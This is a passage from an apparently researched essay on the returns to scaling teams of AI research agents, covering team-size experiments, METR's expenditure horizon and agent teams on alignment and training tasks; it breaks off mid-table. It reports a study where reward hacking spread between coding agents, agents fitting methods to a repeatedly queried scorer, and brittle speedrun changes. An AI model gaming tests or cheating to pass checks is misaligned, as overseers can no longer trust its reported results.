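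The choice of comparison can even determine whether an estimate shows any progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word and need about half as much compute as an ordinary Transformer of the same quality. If a company trains ever larger models of this kind without inventing anything, their advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

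The largest figures come from extrapolating experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have made the LSTM scale more steeply. They didn't test data improvements, fine-tuning or reasoning methods, and the last two account for much recent progress. Epoch AI adds that AI capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, and that this is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

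### Research with small experiments

A company with many agents and few chips would have to rely on small experiments, which could miss an innovation as important as the Transformer. A method that helps only slightly in a small model may help a great deal in a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Relying on small experiments could also lead the company to waste large runs on ideas that don't scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale.

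*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago (2025), suggests that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. If so, adding agents without more chips would mostly produce the less valuable improvements.

But small experiments can also show how a method's benefit changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale by training a series of very small models and comparing the slopes of the scaling trends. Agents could do this routinely for every promising idea. They would still need some large runs to check that the trends continue, but perhaps far fewer than a company that tests each idea at full size. Forethought cites OpenAI's success in predicting some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute,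 but predicting how a known training recipe scales is easier than predicting which of many new ones will scale best.

Improving data may take less experiment compute than developing new algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that agents might achieve a lot by building better practice environments for other agents, though it doesn't know how far this could go. It considers runaway progress from software alone less likely than it did before reviewing this evidence, but doesn't rule it out.

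### The case for new experiments

More years of the same data would not solve these problems. As long as companies keep hiring people and buying chips at the same time, the data will contain few examples of one growing without the other. Erdil and colleagues conclude that better statistical methods can't make up for poor measures of research input and output. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. Epoch AI proposes testing algorithms at larger scales and studying how progress changes when researchers are short of compute.

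A trial could randomly assign different compute budgets to teams of the same size and ability, and compare how much each team improves a model. Other teams could have the same budget but different numbers of researchers. Together, the two comparisons could show how far people can make up for missing compute, with no need to infer it from prices.

Such trials would be expensive. Only a few companies can afford to check whether a discovery works at the largest scale, and they would have to give some of their researchers less compute than they could use. A trial lasting a few months would also miss ideas that take years to produce results. Historical data still have some value because they cover entire research programmes, including their failures and rare breakthroughs.

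Neither the historical data nor a trial with human teams would show what happens with millions of agents. The companies in Whitfill and Wu's data employed at most a few thousand people each, and their model treats every unit of labour as identical, so it cannot represent a researcher who thinks thirty times faster or knows every published result. A σ that holds when staff double might not hold when they increase a thousandfold, since the most obvious ways of saving compute, such as catching bugs before a run, can be exhausted. Human teams may also never have come near the ceiling that Trammell describes. Agents make it much cheaper to test larger numbers directly, because a researcher can run a thousand copies of one model for a few hours without hiring anyone.

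## Experiments that vary the number of AI agents

By late 2026, researchers had given the same tasks to AI teams of different sizes, from a single agent to 1,024 copies of one model. In some experiments, adding agents kept improving the result, while in others four agents did better than eight. The tasks varied in how easily agents could divide them, and only some experiments gave larger teams more computing power.

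### Independent attempts

The simplest way to use N agents is best-of-N, in which each agent attempts the whole task alone and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring attempt. Because the agents don't communicate, there is no coordination overhead, but they can't build on one another's discoveries. The method also needs a reliable way to score the attempts.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the returns to adding agents on 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and locating the source of groundwater pollution. An automatic scorer graded the results. On each task, about 100 separate copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, worked for 12 hours (six hours on one task).

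Wang and colleagues estimated the best score from two runs by averaging the better score in every possible pair, and did the same for larger groups. For example, if five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the average score is 5.4, the better of two runs averages 7.1, and the best of all five is 9.

Returns fell quickly. On every task, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 agents achieved. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the pattern is roughly

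expected best of N agents ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Here μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation (the spread of scores around the average), and ln is the natural logarithm. In one task, agents had to train a model that classifies the nodes of a network. Their scores averaged 52.1 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.8. An exact calculation for a normal distribution gives an expected best score of 70 for 10 agents, 82 for 100 and 90 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The measured best scores for 10 and 100 agents were close to these, at 69.1 and 81.5.

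### Small teams against one large team

Wang and colleagues then let agents communicate. Each agent still had its own copy of the task, but it could read and post notes on its team's shared forum. The teams had no roles or manager, and a team's score was its best member's score. The researchers could run 100 agents separately, in ten teams of ten, or as one team of 100.

| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 agents | Best of ten teams of 10 |
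|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs (% completed) | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Classifying network nodes (0–100) | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Groundwater pollution (points) | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid (0–100) | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Fast text generation on a chip (tokens per millisecond) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. Their lead was largest in formal proofs, where few agents made much progress alone. The teams lost most clearly in text generation, where almost every attempt failed and scored zero, so the agents had little to share.

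The formula also works for teams. A budget of B agents in teams of k pays for B/k teams, so

expected best ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

where μ and σ now describe the scores of whole teams. On the network task, teams of ten had an average of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. With B = 100, the formula gives 52.1 + 11.8 × 3.035, or 87.9, for independent agents and 79.0 + 8.5 × 2.146, or 97.2, for ten teams. Both figures are too high, because the square root overstates the gain from extra attempts when there are only 10 or 100 of them, but they show why the teams win. Ten teams have fewer chances of a lucky result than 100 agents do, which costs them part of the second term. Their average is 27 points higher, which more than makes up for it.

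A single team of 100 has only one chance, so B/k is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the expected score is the team's average. Making the team bigger helps only if it raises that average. Wang and colleagues tried teams this large on four tasks, and on all four the score fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8–30%. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 also did worse than the best of 100 agents that had never communicated.

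Copying probably explains much of this. In one team of nine working on groundwater pollution, an agent posted a new best solution and six of its eight teammates resubmitted it within ten minutes. Eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying helps a small team because it spreads good ideas to everyone. But it can leave all the agents in a team of 100 refining the same idea, when ten separate teams might have refined ten different ideas.

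Some agents tried to avoid duplication by announcing an experiment before running it. Agents in 86% of the groundwater teams did this without being asked. However, in the two runs where Wang and colleagues could match announcements to submissions, a third of the announcements named a solution that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

The evidence on very large teams is thin, with only one or two runs of 100 agents on each of the four tasks. Teams of 64 and 100 also saw only unread posts and the newest 100 titles in the forum's listing, while teams of up to ten saw the full list, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline. Ten agents is also not always the best team size, since two teams of 50 each scored a perfect 100 on the network task.

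On 9 of the 12 tasks, the formula correctly predicts whether teams or independent agents do better. It does badly when scores are far from a bell curve. In the advertisement task, some failed runs made σ large, so the formula overestimated the best of 100 agents and predicted that teams would do 28% worse, when they actually did slightly better.

Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with giving one agent more time. On the network task, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while the better of two separate six-hour agents scored 57.6. The argument that one fast worker can match a group by doing the group's work in turn assumes that the worker uses the extra time well, but these agents mostly kept refining what they had. Starting again from nothing after six hours would have given an agent a second chance at a good idea.

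### Dividing one large job

In all of these tasks, only the best solution counts, but agents building a large program can write separate features and combine them. In *Agensh* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, Zhan, Song and colleagues had teams of up to 1,024 agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours. The five programs included the video converter FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc. Agents could run the original program but not read its code, and they had no internet access. Hidden tests then checked how much of the original's behaviour the new version reproduced.

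With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the average pass rate was 19.3% for one agent, 20.7% for 8, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. Zhan and colleagues tried 1,024 agents on only one program, pandoc, where the pass rate was 33.9% for one agent, 50.9% for 128 and 55.1% for 1,024.

| Programs | Change in team size | Doublings | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 to 8 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
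| All five | 8 to 32 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| All five | 32 to 128 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Pandoc | 1 to 128 | 7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |
| Pandoc | 128 to 1,024 | 3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

From 1 to 128 agents, each doubling added an average of about 1.4 points. Zhan and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the small gain from 1 to 8 agents could be due to chance.

Pass rates understate the returns because agents tend to reproduce the easy features first, which leaves harder work for teams that have already passed more tests. Comparing the time teams need to reach the same pass rate avoids this problem. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment on pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, 32 agents by the 60-minute check, and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents therefore needed about a third of the time, which corresponds to a λ of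 about 0.4.

That estimate is rough. The checks were far apart, and Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds, so only about 60 of the 128 were running after half an hour. The true λ could be higher. The experiment is close to the one Trammell proposed for finding a ceiling on useful parallel work. Gains slowed as the number of agents grew, but there was no sharp cut-off up to 1,024 agents.

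The teams had no manager. Every agent received the same instructions and repeated the same steps:

1. Read the shared notes to see what others had done.
2. Claim a part of the program by posting a short note.
3. Write the code.
4. Compare its behaviour with the original program's.
5. Merge the code into the team's main copy.

If two claims overlapped, the agents resolved the overlap by direct message. They also posted failed approaches so that others wouldn't waste time on them. Zhan and colleagues staggered the agents' launch because a thousand agents starting at once would all have looked for something to claim in an empty project.

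Larger teams developed more elaborate arrangements. In a team of eight, agents agreed how their modules would connect and then wrote them separately. In a team of 32, one agent found an error in code that several others had approved, and the agent that wrote the code fixed the error before the team merged it. In a team of 1,024, some agents specialised in checking and merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work would ask several of these integrators at once, hand the code to the first that replied and cancel the other requests. Part of the extra labour went into coordination, as it does in a large company.

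Coordination also costs money. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) counted the tokens (small pieces of text) that teams of 1 to 32 agents used to build web applications such as an online shop. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, which the researchers treated as evidence that eight is the most efficient size. But an agent can use fewer tokens because it does a smaller share of the job. Total tokens kept rising with team size, so one agent was the cheapest way to build each application. Eight agents would be worth the extra money only if they produced something better or finished sooner, which this comparison of team sizes did not measure.

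### The same computing power split among more agents

In six hours, 128 agents can use about 128 times as much computing power as one agent. Larger teams had this advantage in both Wang and colleagues' and Zhan and colleagues' experiments, and could also run more tests. For a team of 100 agents speeding up code for graphics chips, Wang and colleagues needed 40 chips to run the agents and another 100 to test their code. The results therefore apply to a company that expands its research labour and experiment compute together. They don't show what happens when more agents have to share the same chips for experiments.

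Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents the same total reasoning budget, so each member of a team could do less thinking than an agent working alone. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse.

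Teams did best at financial analysis, where one agent could read a company's regulatory filings while a second followed the news and a third looked at its operations, and the results were easy to combine. Teams did worst at making objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. In a team, only one agent did necessary work. Another researched the recipe and a third checked which blocks were available, although every agent could already see them.

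Communication used up much of the shared budget. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns, meaning steps of reasoning and response, grew with the number of agents n roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Once a team has more than a few members, doubling its size roughly triples the number of turns. If the budget stays the same, each turn must be much shorter. Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four, agents have too little of it left for their own reasoning. But the limit is not that strict. They fitted the formula mostly to small teams, and in a separate test with one to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven.

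With a fixed compute budget, taking the best of several agents' answers (best-of-N) can work better than giving one agent a single long attempt, as the network task showed. Kim and colleagues' independent agents did poorly partly because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them to select the best.

### Questions with a single answer

Some problems can't be divided among agents. On an exam question, for example, a second agent can only give another answer, and its value depends on how often that answer differs from the first agent's.

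Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express this as an effective team size, the number of fully independent agents that would provide as much information:

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if agents answer independently and 1 if they always agree. If ρ is 0.85, a team of 30 agents has an effective size of 30/(1 + 29 × 0.85), or about 1.2 independent agents. If ρ stays the same as the team grows, the effective size never exceeds 1/ρ. In these teams, the Ringelmann effect comes from agents repeating each other's answers rather than from reduced effort.

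Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own twice. After this debate, 30 copies of a small model were worth about 1.2 independent agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on maths problems. When the agents reconsidered their maths answers without seeing one another's, 30 of them were worth about 6 independent agents.

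Debating did not make the agents much more accurate than working alone would have. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 26–28% whether agents debated or only reconsidered their own answers. The gain came from reconsidering the problem, which one agent can do alone.

A small effective team size can reflect accuracy rather than failure, because agents that are nearly always right also nearly always agree. One of the models tested answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, and five copies of it had an effective team size of 1.02. The four extra copies wasted computing power, but they had little left to improve.

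Discussion can also make answers worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents that spoke in turn for three rounds, after which the first agent wrote the final answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the group grew. On abstract algebra, one model scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

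Eight agents produce a longer conversation than four, and models can make more mistakes when they read long texts. To test whether length caused the decline, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that every group read the same amount. The algebra scores come from that test, so length alone can't explain the decline. However, each group answered only 17 questions per subject, three times each. The fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51, which is too small to show exactly where the peak is.

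Research includes both kinds of work. Agents can divide up the writing of a large training program or the search for faster code. Deciding whether an experiment's result is real is more like answering an exam question, and these studies suggest that 30 copies of a model will often all give the same answer.

### Managers and peers

Companies usually coordinate large teams through managers, so Wang and colleagues tested teams with a manager. They removed the forum and had one agent assign work to nine others, which could report only to it. On all three tasks with usable results, these teams did worse than both ordinary teams and independent agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the ordinary teams' average of 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's discoveries only through it.

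Occasionally an agent became a team's leader without being appointed. In one team of five, an agent divided up the search, set rules for everyone and settled a disagreement with a single test. It also told a teammate to stop submitting solutions, and that teammate spent about 50 minutes mostly waiting. The team finished fourth among the ten five-agent teams.

Kim and colleagues got a different result in financial analysis, where teams with a manager improved on a single agent by 80.8% and teams of equals by 74.5%. The work was easy to divide into parts, and a manager with only a few workers is less likely to delay them than one with nine. On the study's other tasks, a manager often gave no advantage. In web research, for example, teams of equals beat a single agent by 9.2%, while managed teams gained almost nothing.

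Managers can also catch mistakes before they spread. Kim and colleagues estimate from the agents' transcripts that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, compared with 4.4-fold when a manager checked the work. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams of separate agents failing 63% of tasks and single agents failing 53%. Cheating can spread too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that in networks of 256 coding agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour also broke the rules to pass a faulty test, compared with 2% of the rest.

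Without a manager, agents have to help one another voluntarily. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether they do, using teams of ten in which every task required information that other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximise the whole team's revenue. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of the best possible result, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, and the more capable o3 reached only 17%.

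To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks well enough. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it stayed at 15%, mainly because its copies often didn't send what others needed. A small payment for sharing helped models with this problem. The result shows that identical copies with the same goal don't automatically cooperate, though these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Zhan and colleagues' newer agents evidently shared enough to build a program together.

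### How stronger models change the result

A model has to be reasonably capable before it benefits from working with other agents. In the agent discussions that Li and colleagues ran, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters never gained from a larger group. A weak agent may be unable to recognise a good suggestion, and each additional agent gives it more bad ones to read.

A very capable agent leaves its teammates little to do. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, single agents succeeded 52% of the time and every kind of team did 2–15% worse. The 45% rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on this and another software benchmark. It is less certain that the rule holds generally, because the statistical link between single-agent success and the effect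 of extra agents was no longer significant when Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated eight of their tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams of ten beat independent agents at every budget on only three of the tasks. On one of those, speeding up an image-recognition network, the teams' lead shrank from 11% with 10 agents to 2% with 100. Teams and independent agents tied on three other tasks, and independent agents did slightly better on formal proofs.

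This limit applies to a given task, so it may not apply to a company that gives its stronger agents harder work. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, single agents used a model much stronger than Qwen3.8-27B but passed only 19% of the tests, and adding agents still helped.

Many weak agents can sometimes outperform a few strong ones. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, Wang and colleagues could run eight ten-agent teams of the smaller Qwen model. In formal proofs, the best Qwen team completed 52.0% of the work, compared with 47.9% for the best GPT-5.6-sol agent. Across eight tasks, the Qwen teams won four of these equal-price comparisons. This is some evidence against Tadepalli's view that no number of weak researchers can replace a strong one, at least when an automatic scorer can select the best attempt. Without a scorer, someone would have to identify the one good solution among 80.

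### Agents with the same ideas

The gain from many independent attempts depends on how much they differ (σ). If copies of a model keep producing the same idea, σ is small and more attempts add little.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five AI models and five ways of prompting or organising them. Each idea started from five published papers. Tang and Yang converted the AI ideas and human papers into points in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together, and measured the average distance within each group in the same area. It was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% closer together.

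The AI ideas also stayed closer to the papers they started from, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same work. One system, Agent Laboratory, told its agents to produce ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were further from the starting papers than the other systems' ideas, but they were also the most similar to one another. GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models without public weights, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

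The 7.5% gap is much smaller than the complete duplication in Trammell's example of a hundred Einsteins. Some of the gap may reflect writing style, since one model tends to describe different ideas in similar words. Tang and Yang also compared untested proposals with published papers by researchers who had years to see what others were doing and choose something else.

Duplication looks more serious in actual attempts at AI research. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on five research tasks, found that separate runs kept producing small variations on one approach under different names. In a task about helping a model learn new things without forgetting old ones, all four methods the agents proposed combined the same two techniques. The instructions strongly encouraged agents to consider many ideas and search the literature, but the agents tended to settle early on one approach, often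 one suggested by the example code they were given. Giving every agent on a large team the same starting code may therefore make some of their work redundant.

Using different models helps somewhat. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, mixing models from three developers raised the limit on effective team size from about 1.8 to 2.9 on maths problems and from 1.2 to 1.9 on the harder general multiple-choice questions. Despite these large proportional gains, a team of 30 was still equivalent to fewer than three independent agents.

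## Agents and humans compared as research budgets grow

An early comparison of agents and humans came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024. Agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had eight. METR points to a similar result in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents and people tried to reproduce published AI research. Agents made quick progress and then slowed down, while people started slowly but kept improving and overtook them.

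### What newer agents do with more time

Newer agents can work for days, but they often use the time poorly. In *ResearchGym*, gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, the agents spent more of their effort on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent used on average only half of the time allowed for seven machine-learning tasks.

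*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two agents on longer projects. Both could check their remaining time, money and computing power at any time, yet finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One tried and rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then never changed its approach again, although it had 110 hours left. The case studies suggest that agents misjudge how much they can do in a few hours because they learned from text about people, who work at a different speed.

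Stopping early may be an easier problem to fix than running out of ideas. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro under several time limits, and its scores rose steadily with more time. Scores at the same point in a run also depended on the total time allowed, which suggests that the agent explored more when it expected to have longer. The first hours of a long run are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would perform under a short deadline.

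### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed expressing the crossing point in dollars, as an agent's "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which the agent makes as much progress as a person would with the same money. The agent makes more progress than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Dollars have an advantage over hours because they can cover wages, model use and experiment compute together.

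METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors train a model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, they have cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than two.

METR's figure of $2,500 in human labour for each 1% improvement rests partly on interviews with two prolific contributors. They reported about 142 hours of work on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled these estimates up to match the contributors' figures. The result was about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded up. This cost hardly changed as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so β, the difficulty exponent in the Jones-type law, was close to zero over that range. METR doubts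 that β would stay close to zero over a wider range.

The true cost could be much higher, because one contributor spent about 500 further hours that year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported per record. METR also left out the cost of their computing, but this matters less, since each spent only $3,000–4,000 on it across all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

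Six models then worked alone, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous use of 32 chips. METR's software prompted the agents to continue when they said they were finished. Because training times vary by chance, METR later reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times.

The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had reported disappeared in these repeats, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 means the first $3,300 spent on it produced a gain of about 1.3%, the same as $3,300 of human labour. With $10,000, people would have achieved a gain of about 4%.

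Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. At 80%, even free use of the models would cut the total cost by only a fifth. METR thinks the agents ran many wasteful experiments because the chips were always available. A less wasteful set-up would cost less but would probably not raise the horizons much, because the agents' progress had already slowed by the time people caught up.

The horizon is sensitive to the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. Counting the contributor's 500 hours of thinking would raise the human cost and therefore the agents' horizons.

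The agents look worse when judged by the quality of their changes. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings. Some changes were brittle, such as stopping training the moment a test happened to reach the target. But the maintainer praised GPT-5.5 for reorganising how training data reaches the chips, the sort of change that people often contribute.

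METR also cautions that the starting program already contained some improvements by agents, so the gains easiest for them to find may have been gone. It adds that the runs measured agents working alone, and that a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. METR discarded an earlier set of runs that began from a 2024 record because the models seemed to remember later records.

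### Agents in the speedrun's own history

Agents have also entered the contest outside METR's experiment. METR classified the contest's first 77 records, from 36 contributors, and found four that credit an agent alongside a person. One came from the company Aster AI Labs. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports that the company's agent needed eight rounds of changes to cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by making better use of the chips' memory. Another agent, Station, discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

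None of the agents' four contributions comes close to the contest's best human ideas, such as Muon, a training method that developers have since used in much larger models. But most recent human contributions don't either, and METR found the agents' four similar to a random sample of them. The records show that agents can improve a program that people have worked on for two years. It is unclear whether the agents were cheaper than people, because the records omit failed attempts, the cost of the agents and how much their human partners directed them.

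### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent beats a person when each has $1,000, running the agent ten times for $10,000 may not do any better. METR explains why with its apple-picking model, in which possible improvements are like apples on a tree. Agents pick the low ones quickly and cheaply but can't reach the others, while people pick slowly at every height.

Suppose an agent can find only four improvements, each worth 1% and costing $250 to find, while people can keep finding improvements at $2,500 per 1%.

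| Total spending | Agent alone | People alone | Agent first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4% | 0.4% | 4% |
| $2,000 | 4% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 4% | 7.6% |
| $20,000 | 4% | 8% | 11.6% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is $10,000. A second identical run costs another $1,000 and adds nothing, because the agent has already made all the progress it can. The company does best by spending $1,000 on the agent and the rest of its budget on people. The agent's 4% gain would have cost $10,000 in human labour, so using the agent saves $9,000.

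The model also predicts that earlier work by agents shortens an agent's horizon, while earlier work by people doesn't, because people pick apples at every height and leave the proportion of low ones unchanged. A stronger AI model can reach higher, so each new generation of agents should bring a burst of progress followed by another stall. Once agents can reach every apple as cheaply as people can, the crossing point disappears. METR notes that if this happened across AI R&D, it would count as full automation under many definitions.

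METR's runs mostly fit this pattern of quick gains followed by a stall, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount of progress. People would still overtake these agents eventually, because METR estimates that human progress grows by a fixed amount with every extra $2,500. Repeating an identical run can also help, since the experiments with Qwen agents showed that identical runs don't find exactly the same things.

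### Agent teams on alignment problems

Anthropic has tested a team of agents on a problem where people had spent a similar amount of effort. The problem comes from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A weak model has to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is

performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

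where each term is a test score and the best possible student is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible student 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including the computing for their experiments. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at METR's $150 an hour, their labour cost $16,800. The agents therefore recovered far more of the gap than the researchers did, at a budget more than five times the longest horizon METR found on the speedrun.

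This comparison favours the agents. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents received the code for those methods and were free to invent others. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them select methods that happened to suit the test.

The researchers also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, two kinds of task that the agents had not used in their search. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training of Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement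 was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten common faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 per agent-hour for the model, five agents would have cost at most about $130 in that time, excluding the cost of chips. A researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

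But the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so some of their lead was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They also tested whether people could help by choosing the research direction. Results were similar in the 30 runs where agents started from a researcher's idea and the 30 where they chose their own. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although vague directions had helped in the earlier experiment. One possible reason is that the newer agents all began with an agent-written survey of earlier methods.

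### Agent teams on language-model training

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on a task much like the speedrun. The team had nine agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, three to propose experiments and six to run them. Each experiment changed the training program of a small language model and tested it for five minutes on one chip. People set the task but did not intervene while the agents worked.

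The team of agents reached a given score in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. In another test, both started from a program that the team had already improved. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments, but the team accepted seven changes in 93, using less than eight hours of chip time. One of the seven only corrected the starting score for noise. Another was an idea the single agent never proposed, so the way a company organises its agents can affect which improvements they find. However, the team used more tokens, because Gao and colleagues matched the number of experiments but not the amount of reasoning.

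To compare agents with humans, Gao and colleagues used 24 biomedical tasks, most of which had public leaderboards. On average, the team placed at the 74th percentile and the single agent at the 66th, with standard errors of 6 and 7 points.

Adding chips sped up the team's work less than proportionally, because the agents' reasoning took just as long. Each experiment ran 1.52 times as fast with two chips as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. Amdahl's law gives similar speedups, 1.54 and 2.11, if 70% of the one-chip time can be divided among the chips.

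*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in METR's runs. It gave four copies 104 hours, and eight chips each, to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a small raw language model, into a useful assistant. The small model's average score on six kinds of task rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the assistant that Qwen's developer built from the same base. On tests that the agents didn't know about, the agents' model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9. The agents' model was better at tasks with many steps and worse at maths and logic.

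The project cost about $11,800, and only 9% of that paid for the agents themselves. Most of the improvement came early. The cost of each extra point rose about fortyfold under the scoring rules the agents worked with, which gave slightly different figures.

| Best score so far | Total spent by then | Cost per extra point |
|---|---|---|
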